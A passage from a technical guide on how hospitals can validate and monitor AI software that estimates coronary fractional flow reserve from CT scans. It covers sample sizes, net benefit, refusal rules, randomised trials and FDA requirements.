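The formula fails when a model misses none of the diseased patients in a study. The square root is then zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% whether the study had three diseased patients or 3,000.

If the true sensitivity were only 95%, the chance of catching all of $n$ diseased patients would be $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$, where it is 4.85%. So 59 diseased patients without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the sensitivity is above 95%. If 1% of patients have the disease, about 5,900 consecutive patients will include 59 with the disease on average, but the hospital has only about an even chance of reaching 59. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 6,900 patients.

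Demanding a perfect score is hard on good models. A model with a true sensitivity of 99% has only a 55% chance of getting 59 out of 59. The hospital can allow a miss or two and keep the same standard of proof, but it then needs more patients:

| Misses allowed | Diseased patients needed | Consecutive patients at 1% prevalence | Chance that a model with 99% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5,900 | 55% |
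| 1 | 93 | 9,300 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 12,400 | 87% |

The hospital has to choose the row before it sees any results, because researchers who plan for 59 patients, see one miss and then continue to 93 have given the model two chances to pass.

### Setting the pass mark from the harms

The figure of 95% is arbitrary until someone decides how bad a miss is. Suppose a patient has a probability $p$ of a significant narrowing. A catheter examination brings a benefit $B$ if the narrowing is there and a harm $H$ if it isn't, so it is worthwhile when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)H$. The two are equal at the threshold probability $p_t$, where

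$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{H}{B} .$$

In the example in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy. A threshold of 5% implies that missing a disease is 19 times as bad as treating a patient unnecessarily, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

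Net benefit uses this ratio to combine both kinds of error in one number. With $TP$ diseased patients correctly flagged and $FP$ false alarms among $n$ patients, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} .$$

In the nine-centre study of CT-FFR, which had 105 participants, the CT scan alone flagged 46 of the 49 with a significant narrowing and raised 26 false alarms. The scan with CT-FFR flagged 44 and raised 13 false alarms. Suppose the cardiologists consider a missed narrowing nine times as bad as an unnecessary catheterisation, which corresponds to a threshold of 10%. The net benefit of the scan alone is then $(46 - 26/9)/105$, or 0.411. The table gives this figure per 1,000 patients and the same calculation for a hospital where only 20% of patients have a significant narrowing.

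| Who gets a catheter | Net benefit, 47% diseased | Net benefit, 20% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 407 | 111 |
| Patients flagged by the CT scan alone | 411 | 146 |
| Patients flagged by the scan with CT-FFR | 405 | 159 |
| Diseased patients only (a perfect test) | 467 | 200 |

The maximum net benefit equals the share of patients who have the disease, as *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* points out, so net benefits from hospitals with different patients are not comparable. Among the study's own patients, CT-FFR does slightly worse than sending everyone for a catheter, though the three policies differ by less than one patient in 105. In the second hospital, CT-FFR is the best of the three. The software and the harm ratio are the same in both columns; only the number of healthy people who can be spared a catheter differs. The second column assumes that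 sensitivity and specificity carry over to the new patients, which is only roughly true. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* recommends adjusting net benefit in this way whenever a study's average risk differs from that of the patients the model will serve.

Doctors may disagree about the ratio of nine, but that doesn't always change the decision. In the study, CT-FFR missed two more patients and spared 13 a needless catheter, so it is the better choice if a miss is less than 6.5 times as bad as a needless catheter. In the second hospital, where prevalence is 20%, the break-even ratio is about 23, so cardiologists would choose CT-FFR whether they thought a miss was five or fifteen times as bad.

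The hospital can now work out a pass mark. Suppose 20% of its patients are diseased and it currently relies on the scan alone, which has a net benefit of 146. A model with a specificity of 80% would raise 160 false alarms per 1,000 patients, which would offset the benefit of 18 correctly flagged cases. To match the scan, the model has to flag about 164 of the 200 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 82%.

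The lower end of the confidence interval should be above the required minimum, because the estimate could exceed it by chance. A model that flags 32 of 36 diseased patients has a sensitivity of 89%, but its interval starts at 79%, so it fails. If it flags 125 of 139, the interval starts at 85% and it passes.

Net benefit is still an average over all patients, so twelve missed aneurysms in 1,000 patients would barely affect it if the model did well on everyone else. The hospital should therefore keep a separate pass mark for each omitted disease, with a harm ratio that reflects the harm of missing it. A missed aneurysm that might burst should have a higher ratio than a missed borderline narrowing.

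### Estimates close to the threshold

A doctor who orders a catheter only when CT-FFR is 0.80 or less is treating a miss and a needless catheter as equally bad, perhaps without intending to. If the estimate has a typical error of 0.08, as in the error budget, and no average bias, a patient with an estimate of exactly 0.80 has about an even chance of a significant narrowing. Doctors who fear a miss more should send patients for a catheter at higher estimates:

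| A miss compared with a needless catheter | Threshold probability | Order a catheter if the estimate is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 0.80 |
| 4 times as bad | 20% | 0.87 |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 0.90 |
| 19 times as bad | 5% | 0.93 |

The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that true values are spread evenly around 0.80. Where most patients are healthy, the real cut-offs would be somewhat lower. Still, the last row matches the pooled data on 908 narrowings, in which doctors needed an estimate above 0.93 to be 95% certain.

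The higher cut-offs can remove most of the model's benefit. *Artificial Intelligence-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve in Routine Clinical Practice* describes another program, which estimates FFR from catheter X-rays instead of CT scans. Its estimates for 504 vessels with intermediate narrowings averaged 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If they follow a bell curve, nearly three quarters of them are below 0.90. A hospital with similar patients, a similar error and a ratio of nine would spare only about a quarter of its patients a wire measurement.

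The study reports accuracy separately for borderline vessels, and a hospital should ask for this too. The program was right for 91.4% of the 151 vessels with wire measurements between 0.75 and 0.85, a range that spans the cut-off. But a doctor using the software sees the estimate, not the wire measurement. The more useful figure is therefore the accuracy for patients whose estimate falls in a range fixed in advance, such as the 61.8% for cFFR estimates between 0.70 and 0.79.

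It also helps to know how far each missed case was from the cutoff. *Invasive fractional-flow-reserve prediction by coronary CT angiography using artificial intelligence* compares a neural network with a flow simulation on 39 narrowings, 11 of them significant. The network missed one, with a measured FFR of 0.78, and the simulation missed two, at 0.79 and 0.74. A second wire measurement might have put the 0.79 on the other side of the cutoff. Missing a narrowing at 0.60 would be much more worrying, but a count of misses treats both errors alike. The study is also too small to support approving either program, since the exact 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 10 out of 11 starts at 59%.

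### Why a correlation is not a pass mark

Vendors often quote the correlation between their estimates and pressure-wire measurements, but programs with similar correlations can have very different false-alarm rates. *Clinical Impact of CT-Based FFR in Everyday Cardiology* reports a correlation of 0.57 and a specificity of 87% for a Toshiba program, and a correlation of 0.59 and a specificity of 65% for an early Siemens one.

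Correlation also depends on how varied the patients are. If errors are independent of the true values, then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}} .$$

Software with an error of 0.08 gets a correlation of 0.66 when the true FFR of the test patients has a standard deviation of 0.07, and 0.88 when the standard deviation is 0.15. A developer can therefore raise the correlation without changing the software, by recruiting more patients with very tight arteries and more with clear ones.

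A hospital should set limits on both the average error and the range that contains 95% of individual errors. For the X-ray program, the average error was 0.00 and the range was −0.15 to 0.15. The abstract labels that range a confidence interval, which is a mistake to watch for. A confidence interval for the average error of 504 vessels would extend less than 0.01 either way. A reader misled by the label would think the average was uncertain and miss how far off the estimate for a single patient can be.

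### Guidance on sample size

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise against relying on it, because the number needed also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions vary. For their example, a model that predicts the risk that a patient in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, the rule would require 233 patients. In studies of that size, the observed risk for patients given the same predicted risk could vary by 20 to 25 percentage points from one study to the next. Their own calculation requires 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate.

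A separate method sets the number of patients for validating models that predict a quantity, as CT-FFR does. It calculates how many patients are needed to estimate each of four things, then takes the largest number: the share of variation the model explains ($R^2$), its average error, whether its errors grow or shrink along the scale, and the spread of the errors. For a model that predicts pain on a scale of 0 to 100, with an expected $R^2$ of 0.40, the four numbers were 886, 184, 258 and 235, so the study needs 886 patients.

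For the cFFR model, which had an $R^2$ of 0.53 against the wire, the same kind of calculation gives about 720 narrowings. The developers tested it on 125. The hospital would also need extra patients to make up for those without a usable result. If the software failed as often as CorEx did in the Italian study (27 of 87 patients), the hospital would have to recruit about 1,040 patients in total.

*Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* describes an alternative that also accounts for the net benefit likely to be gained from a study of a given size. This could suit a hospital with a limited budget, since a larger study is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. For a hospital that already has an archive, Riley and colleagues suggest working backwards from the archive's size to find how narrow an interval it can give, before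 anyone spends months preparing scans.

### Predictive values and enriched samples

Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value changes with the prevalence $\pi$, the share of people who have the disease, because it depends on diseased and healthy people together:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})} .$$

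The X-ray program had a sensitivity of 90.2%, a specificity of 94.9% and a positive predictive value of 83.5%, which implies that about 22% of the vessels were diseased. If only 5% were diseased, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 48%, so more than half of the program's warnings would be false. A hospital should calculate the positive predictive value for its own patients instead of relying on the one in the brochure.

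For a rare disease, recruiting consecutive patients wastes most of the effort on people who don't have it. In enriched sampling, researchers recruit every patient with the disease and only a random sample of the rest. For example, a program might screen for aortic aneurysms in a group of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have one. The researchers examine all 100 and a random 400 of the other 9,900. The program correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 40 of the 400.

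Sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and need no correction, because the researchers calculate sensitivity only among people with the condition and specificity only among people without it. The positive predictive value does need correction. In the study, 90 of 130 warnings are correct, or 69%. But each of the 400 people without the condition represents 24.75 people in the full group, so the 40 false alarms represent 990, and only 90 of 1,080 warnings would be correct, or 8%.

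*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* recommends this kind of weighting for net benefit too. Here, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, weighting lowers the net benefit from 171 per 1,000 people to −2, so screening with this program would be slightly worse than not screening at all.

Weighting works only if the 400 are a random sample of the people without the disease and the 100 are typical of those with it. If the researchers fill the 100 with large, obvious aneurysms, the measured sensitivity will be too high and weighting cannot correct it. Weighting also magnifies chance error. If 40 of the 400 people get false alarms, the interval for the false-alarm rate is 7% to 13%, or 700 to 1,280 false alarms in the full group.

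### The checklists

Several checklists cover how to report or judge a study of a medical model. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for reports on prediction models, including a justification of the sample size and confidence intervals for key subgroups. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions to help readers judge how well researchers built a model and how biased their test of it may be. STARD-AI (2025) covers reports on diagnostic accuracy, so it fits most CT-FFR studies best.

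| Checklist | Purpose | What it covers about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting a prediction model | Sources, reasons for choosing them, how representative they are, and how they differ from the test data |
| STARD-AI | Reporting a diagnostic accuracy study | Where the data came from, who labelled it and how, and what processing it went through |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging quality and risk of bias | Whether the sources were appropriate, and whether the inclusions and exclusions left a representative group |

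The STARD-AI row follows the summary in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such checklists, lists length and a lack of detailed instructions for authors among STARD-AI's limitations.

The items in TRIPOD+AI and the questions in PROBAST+AI do not mention simulated patients, so a vendor could answer them with one line about "12,000 synthetic cases". A hospital should insist on a full account of where the data came from. For a blood-flow surrogate, that means the scans or published measurements behind the generator, the range of every setting, and the simulator that computed the answers. TRIPOD+AI also requires researchers to compare the distribution of important inputs in the training and test data. For cFFR, that would mean comparing the severity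 and length of the narrowings in the simulated trees with those in the patients, which would provide most of a coverage table.

Developers often balance their data so that diseased and healthy cases are equally common. PROBAST+AI includes a question on whether they tested the model on data without that balancing. If they didn't, the hospital has to reweight the results as above.

A study can complete the TRIPOD+AI checklist and still be poor, and Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality. Readers can judge quality with PROBAST+AI or QUADAS-3, a revised tool for diagnostic accuracy studies. Rutjes (2026), in *QUADAS-3*, explains that readers now judge each estimate separately instead of the study as a whole. This suits models with gaps in their training data, since one study can give a sound estimate of sensitivity for ordinary narrowings and an unreliable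 one for aneurysms. When a study compares a model with doctors, *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* adds QUADAS-C, whose extra questions include whether the same patients had both tests and whether the people interpreting one test knew the results of the other.

### Diseases too rare to study properly

If one patient in 1,000 has a condition, finding 59 cases takes about 59,000 patients. A hospital that scans 2,000 people a year would need about 30 years, and longer if only some of those people have a wire measurement. Riley and colleagues suggest enlarging a study by combining patient records from several studies or hospitals. Thirty hospitals of that size could find the cases in about a year if they agreed beforehand on the reference standard and on how to trace the vessels. They should also report results by hospital, because 59 cases from one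 specialist centre may all have been scanned on the same machine and handled by the same person.

A hospital with fewer cases can still calculate the lowest sensitivity that remains plausible. After $n$ cases without a miss, it is $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 74% for 10 cases, 86% for 20 and 90% for 30. Someone then has to use the disease's harm ratio to decide whether, for example, 86% is acceptable, and put that decision in writing.

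It is much easier to reject a model with a small study than to approve one. If the model is right for only 4 of 10 aneurysm patients, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 12% to 74%, and even the upper limit is low enough to reject it for aneurysms without recruiting more patients. Testing ten patients is therefore worthwhile even when a study can't recruit 59. Comparing the model's output with its simulator's on diseased shapes can justify rejecting it even earlier.

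If a model passes these tests but on too few cases, the safest choice is to exclude the disease from the intended use. A vendor who wants the exclusion lifted can pay for a later study, which would need to pool wire measurements from the excluded patients with those from other hospitals.

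## First use in the clinic: silent running, refusals and monitoring

A study measures a model's accuracy on the patients researchers chose and the scans they could read. Routine care also includes the patients and scans the study left out, so a hospital should introduce a model in stages even after it has passed its tests.

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is a warning about training on invented patients. The health news site STAT reported in 2018 that Watson had learned from hypothetical cases instead of real patients' records, and that internal IBM documents described some of its recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. Doctors had made up the cases, so the training data included only the complications they thought of. The treatments treated as correct were also the doctors' own judgements, whereas a blood-flow model at least learns from results calculated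 with equations.

### The silent period

In a silent period, the software analyses every eligible scan but the treating doctors make their decisions without seeing its output, so a wrong estimate harms nobody. *The impact of transcatheter aortic valve replacement* describes a similar arrangement, in which a laboratory ran cFFR for heart-valve patients and the clinicians did not know the estimates. A hospital's silent period should take all patients as they come and use the same staff who will trace the arteries afterwards.

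The hospital first learns how often the software gives no usable answer and which patients fall in the empty rows of the coverage table. If one patient in 200 has a coronary aneurysm, 600 consecutive scans have a 95% chance of including at least one such patient. A single case is too few to measure accuracy, but it shows whether the software refuses the scan or returns a number.

The silent period is also the best time to count misses. Suppose doctors order a wire measurement for 60 patients, 20 of them have a significant narrowing, and the software would have cleared five of those 20. Its sensitivity in this group is 75%. If the hospital had acted on the software from the first day, those five would have gone home without a measurement, and the hospital would have recorded only 15 significant narrowings, all flagged, for an apparent sensitivity of 100%. The 60 patients are still a group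 selected by doctors, but the software did not influence the selection.

Someone has to decide beforehand what to do if the software gives a very low estimate for a patient the doctors have sent home. A cardiologist outside the treating team could review such cases every week and contact the doctor when the scan supports the estimate. The hospital should keep the doctor's original decision on record, because the comparison depends on it.

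### Supervised use

A silent period can't show how the estimate changes decisions, so in the next stage doctors write down what they would do without it and then see it. Suppose they planned 60 catheter examinations for 100 patients, then cancelled 20 and added five after seeing the estimates. The hospital can review those 25 cases one by one. If a patient whose examination was cancelled had an estimate close to 0.80, the hospital can still go ahead with the wire, because the result is in doubt.

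This stage also tests the people who operate the software. DEEPVESSEL FFR, a program from the Chinese company Keya Medical, estimates FFR with a neural network. According to the FDA's 2022 summary, reproduced by Innolitics, trained analysts correct the outline of the arteries when necessary. The company tested how much the results varied between analysts and between days. A hospital should repeat that test with its own staff, who may have less time for each scan.

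### Randomised evidence for CT-FFR

Neither stage shows whether patients are better off. To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign patients to care with or without the software and follow both groups. A hospital doesn't need its own trial if someone has already tested the same software on similar patients for the same decision. It should insist on a trial when a model would replace an established test and a miss could be fatal.

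*On-Site Computed Tomography-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve to Guide Management of Patients* (2023) reports TARGET, a trial at six Chinese hospitals of 1,216 patients with a narrowing of 30% to 90% on a CT scan. Under the trial's protocol, *The effect of on-site CT-derived fractional flow reserve on the management* (Yang, Shan and colleagues, 2020), doctors sent patients in the software group for catheter angiography if their estimated fractional flow reserve was 0.80 or less, and recommended drugs for the others.

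The software appears as DeepFFR in the protocol and as Keya's DeepVessel FFR in Healio's *On-site FFR-CT using machine learning reduces invasive procedures in stable CAD* (2023). According to *Clinical Impact of CT-Based FFR in Everyday Cardiology*, the developers trained the network on solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, and Yi and colleagues describe similar training. TARGET therefore tested a network that learned from simulated flow. Neither account specifies whether the arteries came from patients or from a generator, so the trial is not evidence that simulated anatomy is good enough.

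FUSION, a trial at 12 Dutch hospitals, tested the American company HeartFlow's software on 528 patients with narrowings of 50% to 90%. HeartFlow simulates blood flow separately for each patient, as *Current State of Computed Tomography Derived Fractional Flow Reserve (FFR-CT)* explains, so its trials don't test for gaps in a network's training data. They do show what doctors can gain from a CT-FFR number. The one-year FUSION results below come from AJMC's *FFRCT Helps Cut Unnecessary Heart Angiograms by 44%* (2026).

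| Share of all patients | TARGET, with CT-FFR | TARGET, usual care | FUSION, with CT-FFR | FUSION, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had catheter angiography | 69% | 79% | 43% | 61% |
| Had angiography that the trial counted as unnecessary | 20% | 37% | 22% | 39% |
| Had a stent or bypass | 50% | 43% | 20% | 20% |

In both trials, the software cut unnecessary angiography by 17 percentage points, but the trials defined "unnecessary" differently. FUSION counted examinations that found no obstructive disease. TARGET's protocol planned to do the same, but the published trial also counted patients with obstructive disease whom doctors then left untreated. The doctors knew which group each patient was in, and a doctor who trusted a low estimate might have been readier to insert a stent, in which case the patient's angiography would no longer count as unnecessary. In TARGET, 104 fewer people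 in the software group had an unnecessary angiography, but only 62 fewer had angiography at all. The difference of 42 matches the 42 additional people in that group who had a stent or bypass.

Those additional treatments produced no measurable benefit within a year. Symptoms and quality of life improved equally in both groups. The hazard ratio for serious heart events was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.30, so the trial could not rule out a 30% increase. FUSION was also too small to settle this.

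In FUSION, care cost more in the CT-FFR group, at €3,842 per patient against €3,415, with each analysis priced at €1,000. If every patient in that group had one analysis, the two groups would have cost the same at a price of about €570 per analysis. In TARGET, costs tended to be lower with the software, but the difference could have been due to chance.

A third trial, PRECISE, tested a strategy that included CT-FFR and let doctors postpone testing for patients at minimal risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Prospective Randomized Trial of the Optimal Evaluation of Cardiac Symptoms and Revascularization* (2023) reports fewer invasive angiograms than with usual care and no increase in deaths or heart attacks at one year. Because the strategy combined both changes, the trial doesn't isolate the effect of CT-FFR.

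Random assignment doesn't fill gaps in coverage either. TARGET excluded people with an earlier stent or bypass, a left main artery narrowed by more than half, or disease in all three main arteries. The software may fail on these patients, and the trial would not show it.

### How software can recognise an unfamiliar case

A model should refuse to give an estimate when the patient has a disease that was missing from its training data. In *Imaging-Derived Coronary Fractional Flow Reserve*, a review of CT-FFR and similar methods, Zhu, Hossen and colleagues (2026) call for quality checks that stop poor cases before they reach the doctor, and for a safe alternative when confidence is low. CT-FFR services already reject some scans, often because the heart moved, but an unfamiliar disease on a sharp scan is harder to notice than blur.

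One way to recognise such a case is to measure how far the vessel is from the training shapes. Romor and colleagues computed a score of this kind for the aorta, though they used it to choose training cases and not to refuse patients. If $d_i$ lists how far each point of aorta $i$ lies from the template, and $T$ is the set of training aortas, the score is

$$a(i) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\lVert d_i-d_j\rVert .$$

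The average distance to the training cases needs no flow simulation, but it has two weaknesses as a refusal rule. The first is that it can hide a gap in the middle of the data. Suppose half the training aortas are 15 mm wide and half are 35 mm. A 25 mm aorta is 10 mm from all of them. A 15 mm aorta is 0 mm from half and 20 mm from the rest, which also averages 10 mm, although the training data include many 15 mm aortas and none near 25 mm. The distance to the nearest few training cases would distinguish the two.

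The score also understates local disease because it averages over all points. Suppose a coarctation moves 2% of an aorta's points by 4 mm, while a harmless difference in the position of the arch moves half of them by 10 mm. The root mean square over all points is 0.6 mm for the coarctation and 7 mm for the harmless difference, so a threshold that tolerates healthy variation would not flag the coarctation. In the tests on unseen aortas, those with coarctations were closer to the training shapes than the supposedly healthy ones, yet the network failed on both.

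Checks on local measurements avoid this dilution. Software can measure the vessel's narrowest width relative to the width on either side, and compare the result with the smallest value in the training set. For cFFR, it could check each of the 28 inputs against its training range, though a combination of values can still be new when each is within range.

A detector that scores a whole X-ray or CT scan faces the same difficulty. A new scanner changes every pixel but a small tumour changes only a few, so a detector that catches scans from an unfamiliar machine may still miss an unfamiliar disease. A hospital can test this by running the software on archived scans of patients with the omitted disease and counting how many it refuses. If it refuses all of 20, the hospital can be 95% confident that the refusal rate for that disease is above 86%.

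### Disagreement among networks

Software can also compare the answers of several networks, or of one network run repeatedly with small random changes, as Romor and colleagues did. They averaged the variance of the predicted velocity over the vessel, which again dilutes a local problem. The largest disagreement at any one place would be a better warning.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right, though it may be stronger evidence when the models differ in design. In Rocha and colleagues' experiment with $x^2$, the three types of network would have disagreed outside the training range, while three copies of the sigmoid network would probably all have levelled off.

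### Violation of the flow equations

Romor and colleagues propose estimating the network's error from the residual, the amount by which a predicted velocity violates the equations of fluid flow. This check does not depend on the training cases. On their 100 ordinary test aortas, the residual was large where the velocity error was large.

For a new patient, however, a hospital cannot compute this residual without running the full simulation, because the network does not predict the pressure and acceleration that the equations also need.

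The hospital can compute the divergence, $\nabla\cdot\hat{u}$, from the predicted velocity alone, which shows whether blood appears or vanishes anywhere. A result from Romor and colleagues suggests that divergence could work for refusals. When they used it to choose training cases, it did badly with small training sets because it picked too many unusual shapes, which are what a refusal rule is meant to pick out. But all the candidates came from a generator of healthy aortas, so the result doesn't show that divergence would pick out disease.

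Checking divergence also doesn't test the physics that matters most in a narrowing. If a network predicts that blood leaves a tight narrowing, slows smoothly and fills the vessel again, the divergence is zero because no blood has appeared or vanished. Only the momentum equation, which requires the pressure, would show that the jet and eddies are missing.

The full check would need a network that also predicts pressure and covers the whole heartbeat. For a simulator that assumes steady flow, as many coronary ones do, the rate of change is zero, so a network predicting velocity and pressure at every point would be enough. The cFFR network returns only FFR values, which leaves nothing to put into the equations. Its simulator takes 196 seconds per patient, though, so the software could simply run it and compare. (At that speed, a hospital may also wonder how much it needs the network.)

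Even a perfect residual would not reveal errors in the tracing or in the assumed response to the drug, because the equations can balance exactly for the wrong vessel or the wrong flow.

### Refusals against misses

A stricter refusal rule catches more of the model's misses but sends more people for another test. Suppose a model clears 680 patients. Of these, 650 have ordinary coronary disease or none, and the model has missed a significant narrowing in 26 of them. The other 30 have a disease that its training data lacked, and it has missed a significant narrowing in 15 of them. The hospital sends every refused patient for a catheter examination, which finds any significant narrowing.

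| Refusal rule | Ordinary patients refused | Patients with the omitted disease refused | Total refused | Misses left | Needless catheters per extra miss caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 41 | |
| Lenient | 2% | 50% | 28 | 33 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 16% | 84% | 129 | 24 | 11 |
| Strict | 50% | 98% | 354 | 13 | 20 |

The last column compares each rule with the one above it. If doctors consider a miss nine times as bad as a needless catheter, the lenient rule is worthwhile and the middle one narrowly isn't. The percentages are for a detector that would score 0.92 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. Despite that high score, the best of these settings for this hospital fails to flag half the patients with the omitted disease.

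The trade-off is worse when the omitted disease is rarer. If only three of the cleared patients had it, even the lenient rule would lead to about 10 needless catheters for each missed case it caught. For a rare condition that a radiologist can see on the scan, excluding patients by eye would probably lead to fewer needless catheters and be more reliable than using an automatic detector.

### Why refusals count as results

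A developer can make a model look more accurate by having it refuse difficult cases. In the study of 180 patients, cFFR's accuracy would have risen from 83% to 90% if it had refused all 55 narrowings that it placed between 0.70 and 0.79. Its estimates would have been the same, and a quarter of the narrowings would have had no answer.

Study designs can hide refusals. *Rationale and design of a multicenter, prospective, diagnostic clinical study* describes a plan to retrain Keya's software on 250 patients with stents and test it on 81 from other hospitals. The researchers will drop patients with unreadable scans and recruit replacements until they reach the planned number. If a quarter of the scans were unreadable, they would need 108 patients to get 81 readable scans, and the reported accuracy would cover only those 81. Stents blur CT scans, so the number of patients dropped is one of the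 most useful results the study could report.

Missing cases can matter in completed studies too. *Clinical Impact of CT-Based FFR in Everyday Cardiology* reports 269 patients and 358 vessels at ten sites for ADAPT, an international study of DeepVessel FFR. The FDA's summary, apparently of the same study, covers 244 patients and 311 vessels at eight sites and reports an accuracy of 86.8%. If the software had failed on all 47 missing vessels, its accuracy across the full 358 would have been about 75%. Software failure probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since two entire sites are missing, but a buyer should ask why those cases were left out.

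For each row of the coverage table, a hospital should record how many answers were right and wrong, and how many scans the software and the staff each refused. It should also record what happened to the patients whose scans were refused. A randomised trial deals with refusals by counting everyone in the group they were assigned to, as Yang and colleagues planned.

### Monitoring after release

The manufacturer has legal duties once a model is on sale, but only the hospital knows when its scanners and patients change. Zhu and colleagues list differences in scanners, scanning protocols, image quality and disease among the reasons learned models lose accuracy.

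A small change in how wide arteries look can alter treatment. If a new scanner or image setting makes every artery appear 5% wider and the assumed flow stays the same, the calculated friction and jet losses are both divided by the fourth power of 1.05, so the calculated pressure loss falls by about 18%. A patient whose FFR would have been 0.78 now gets 0.82 and is sent home.

The hospital can look for such shifts in the share of patients the software flags. If it normally flags 30% of 150 patients a month, chance alone will move the monthly figure between about 23% and 37%, so a shift to 36% would not stand out in one month. Over six months the range narrows to between 27% and 33%, and the shift would stand out, but by then the software has assessed 900 patients. When a scanner change is planned, the hospital can act earlier by running the software silently on the new machine before anyone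 relies on it there.

Software updates are easier to test, because the same scans can go through both versions. The hospital can keep a fixed set of a few hundred scans, including the omitted diseases and the cases the old version refused, and compare the two versions' answers before it installs an update. A network retrained on patients with stents would need this check. Published evidence also applies to the version that was tested. The FDA's record for DEEPVESSEL FFR shows no authorised predetermined change control plan, which would let the company introduce updates agreed in advance without a new review.

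Accuracy is harder to check once doctors follow the estimates, because few of the patients the software clears will have a wire measurement. The patients it flags do have one, but some were flagged only because random error made their estimate too low. The flagged group's wire readings will therefore be higher on average than its estimates, even if the software has no bias. The hospital should compare the average difference between wire readings and estimates with the one it found in the same range of estimates during the silent period.

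To look for missed cases, the hospital can follow cleared patients and record who later has a heart attack, a catheter examination or a stent. It can also send 20 randomly chosen cleared cases a month for full simulation, at no risk to the patients. This would show where the network's results have drifted from the simulator's, but not where the simulator itself is wrong.

A hospital decision that nobody connects with the software may change the patient mix. If the hospital opens a clinic for people with Kawasaki disease, their scans may go automatically to a model whose training trees contained no aneurysms. The person responsible for exclusions needs to hear about such plans beforehand. The hospital should also name someone with the authority to switch the model off, and write down the results that would require it, such as two missed narrowings below 0.70 in a year. Once the model is off,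 doctors go back to ordering the tests they used before, so the hospital has to keep enough wires, catheter slots and trained staff to do those tests at short notice.

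## What regulators require

A maker must meet legal requirements before it can sell a medical model, and a hospital can add its own conditions by contract. No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom forbids the sale of a model trained on synthetic data. The evidence a maker must provide depends on the model's purpose. For software that estimates fractional flow reserve (FFR), the US rule requires results from patients. Makers are also expected to provide these under EU and UK rules, but they can try to justify leaving them out.

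Nearly everything that regulators have published about synthetic training data is guidance. Unlike laws and regulations, guidance does not bind makers; it describes what a regulator expects, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way. In the FDA's guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement.

### How the United States clears AI devices

US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from device regulation. The FDA revised its guidance on that exemption in January 2026, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the revision as a helpful clarification that makes no fundamental change. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a model that analyses CT scans of arteries is a device.

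A device can reach the US market by three main routes. Makers of high-risk devices apply for premarket approval, the most demanding of the three. A maker with a new kind of device of low or moderate risk can ask for a De Novo classification, and the FDA may then set binding conditions, called special controls, for every later device of that kind. Most other makers use the 510(k) route and show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) confirms that a device with AI can be equivalent to one without it if the intended use is the same and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A network that estimates FFR can therefore be compared with a program that simulates blood flow. Keya's DEEPVESSEL FFR reached the market by the 510(k) route in 2022.

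Section 870.1415 of the FDA's regulations sets special controls for software that simulates blood flow in the coronary arteries. They date from the agency's 2014 decision on HeartFlow's program. A maker must provide bench or other non-clinical evidence that its flow calculations are valid, and clinical data that compare the output with an accepted measurement. The patients in the study must represent those the software is intended for. The maker must also report performance in different risk groups, with confidence intervals, and across the range of scanners.

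These conditions do not mention training data, so they apply equally to a network trained on 12,000 artificial trees and a program with no training set. They cover omitted diseases only through the intended use. If a maker offers its software for all adults with coronary disease, the intended patients include people with coronary aneurysms. A representative sample can still miss them. In a study of 244 patients, the size of Keya's, a condition that affects one person in 200 would appear about once on average, with a 29% chance of not appearing at all.

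The maker can also exclude the condition from the device's intended use, and then it doesn't need evidence for that condition. US law lets doctors use a cleared device on other patients, so an exclusion limits what the company may advertise but leaves enforcement to the hospital.

Section 870.1415 covers coronary software, so it does not apply to a surrogate for coarctation of the aorta. The FDA would decide what clinical evidence to require when it reviewed the device.

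### The FDA's advice on training and test data

The FDA published draft guidance on AI software in January 2025 and listed the final version among its second-tier priorities for the 2026 fiscal year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved the final version to the top tier on 1 October 2026, so the guidance was still a draft that autumn.

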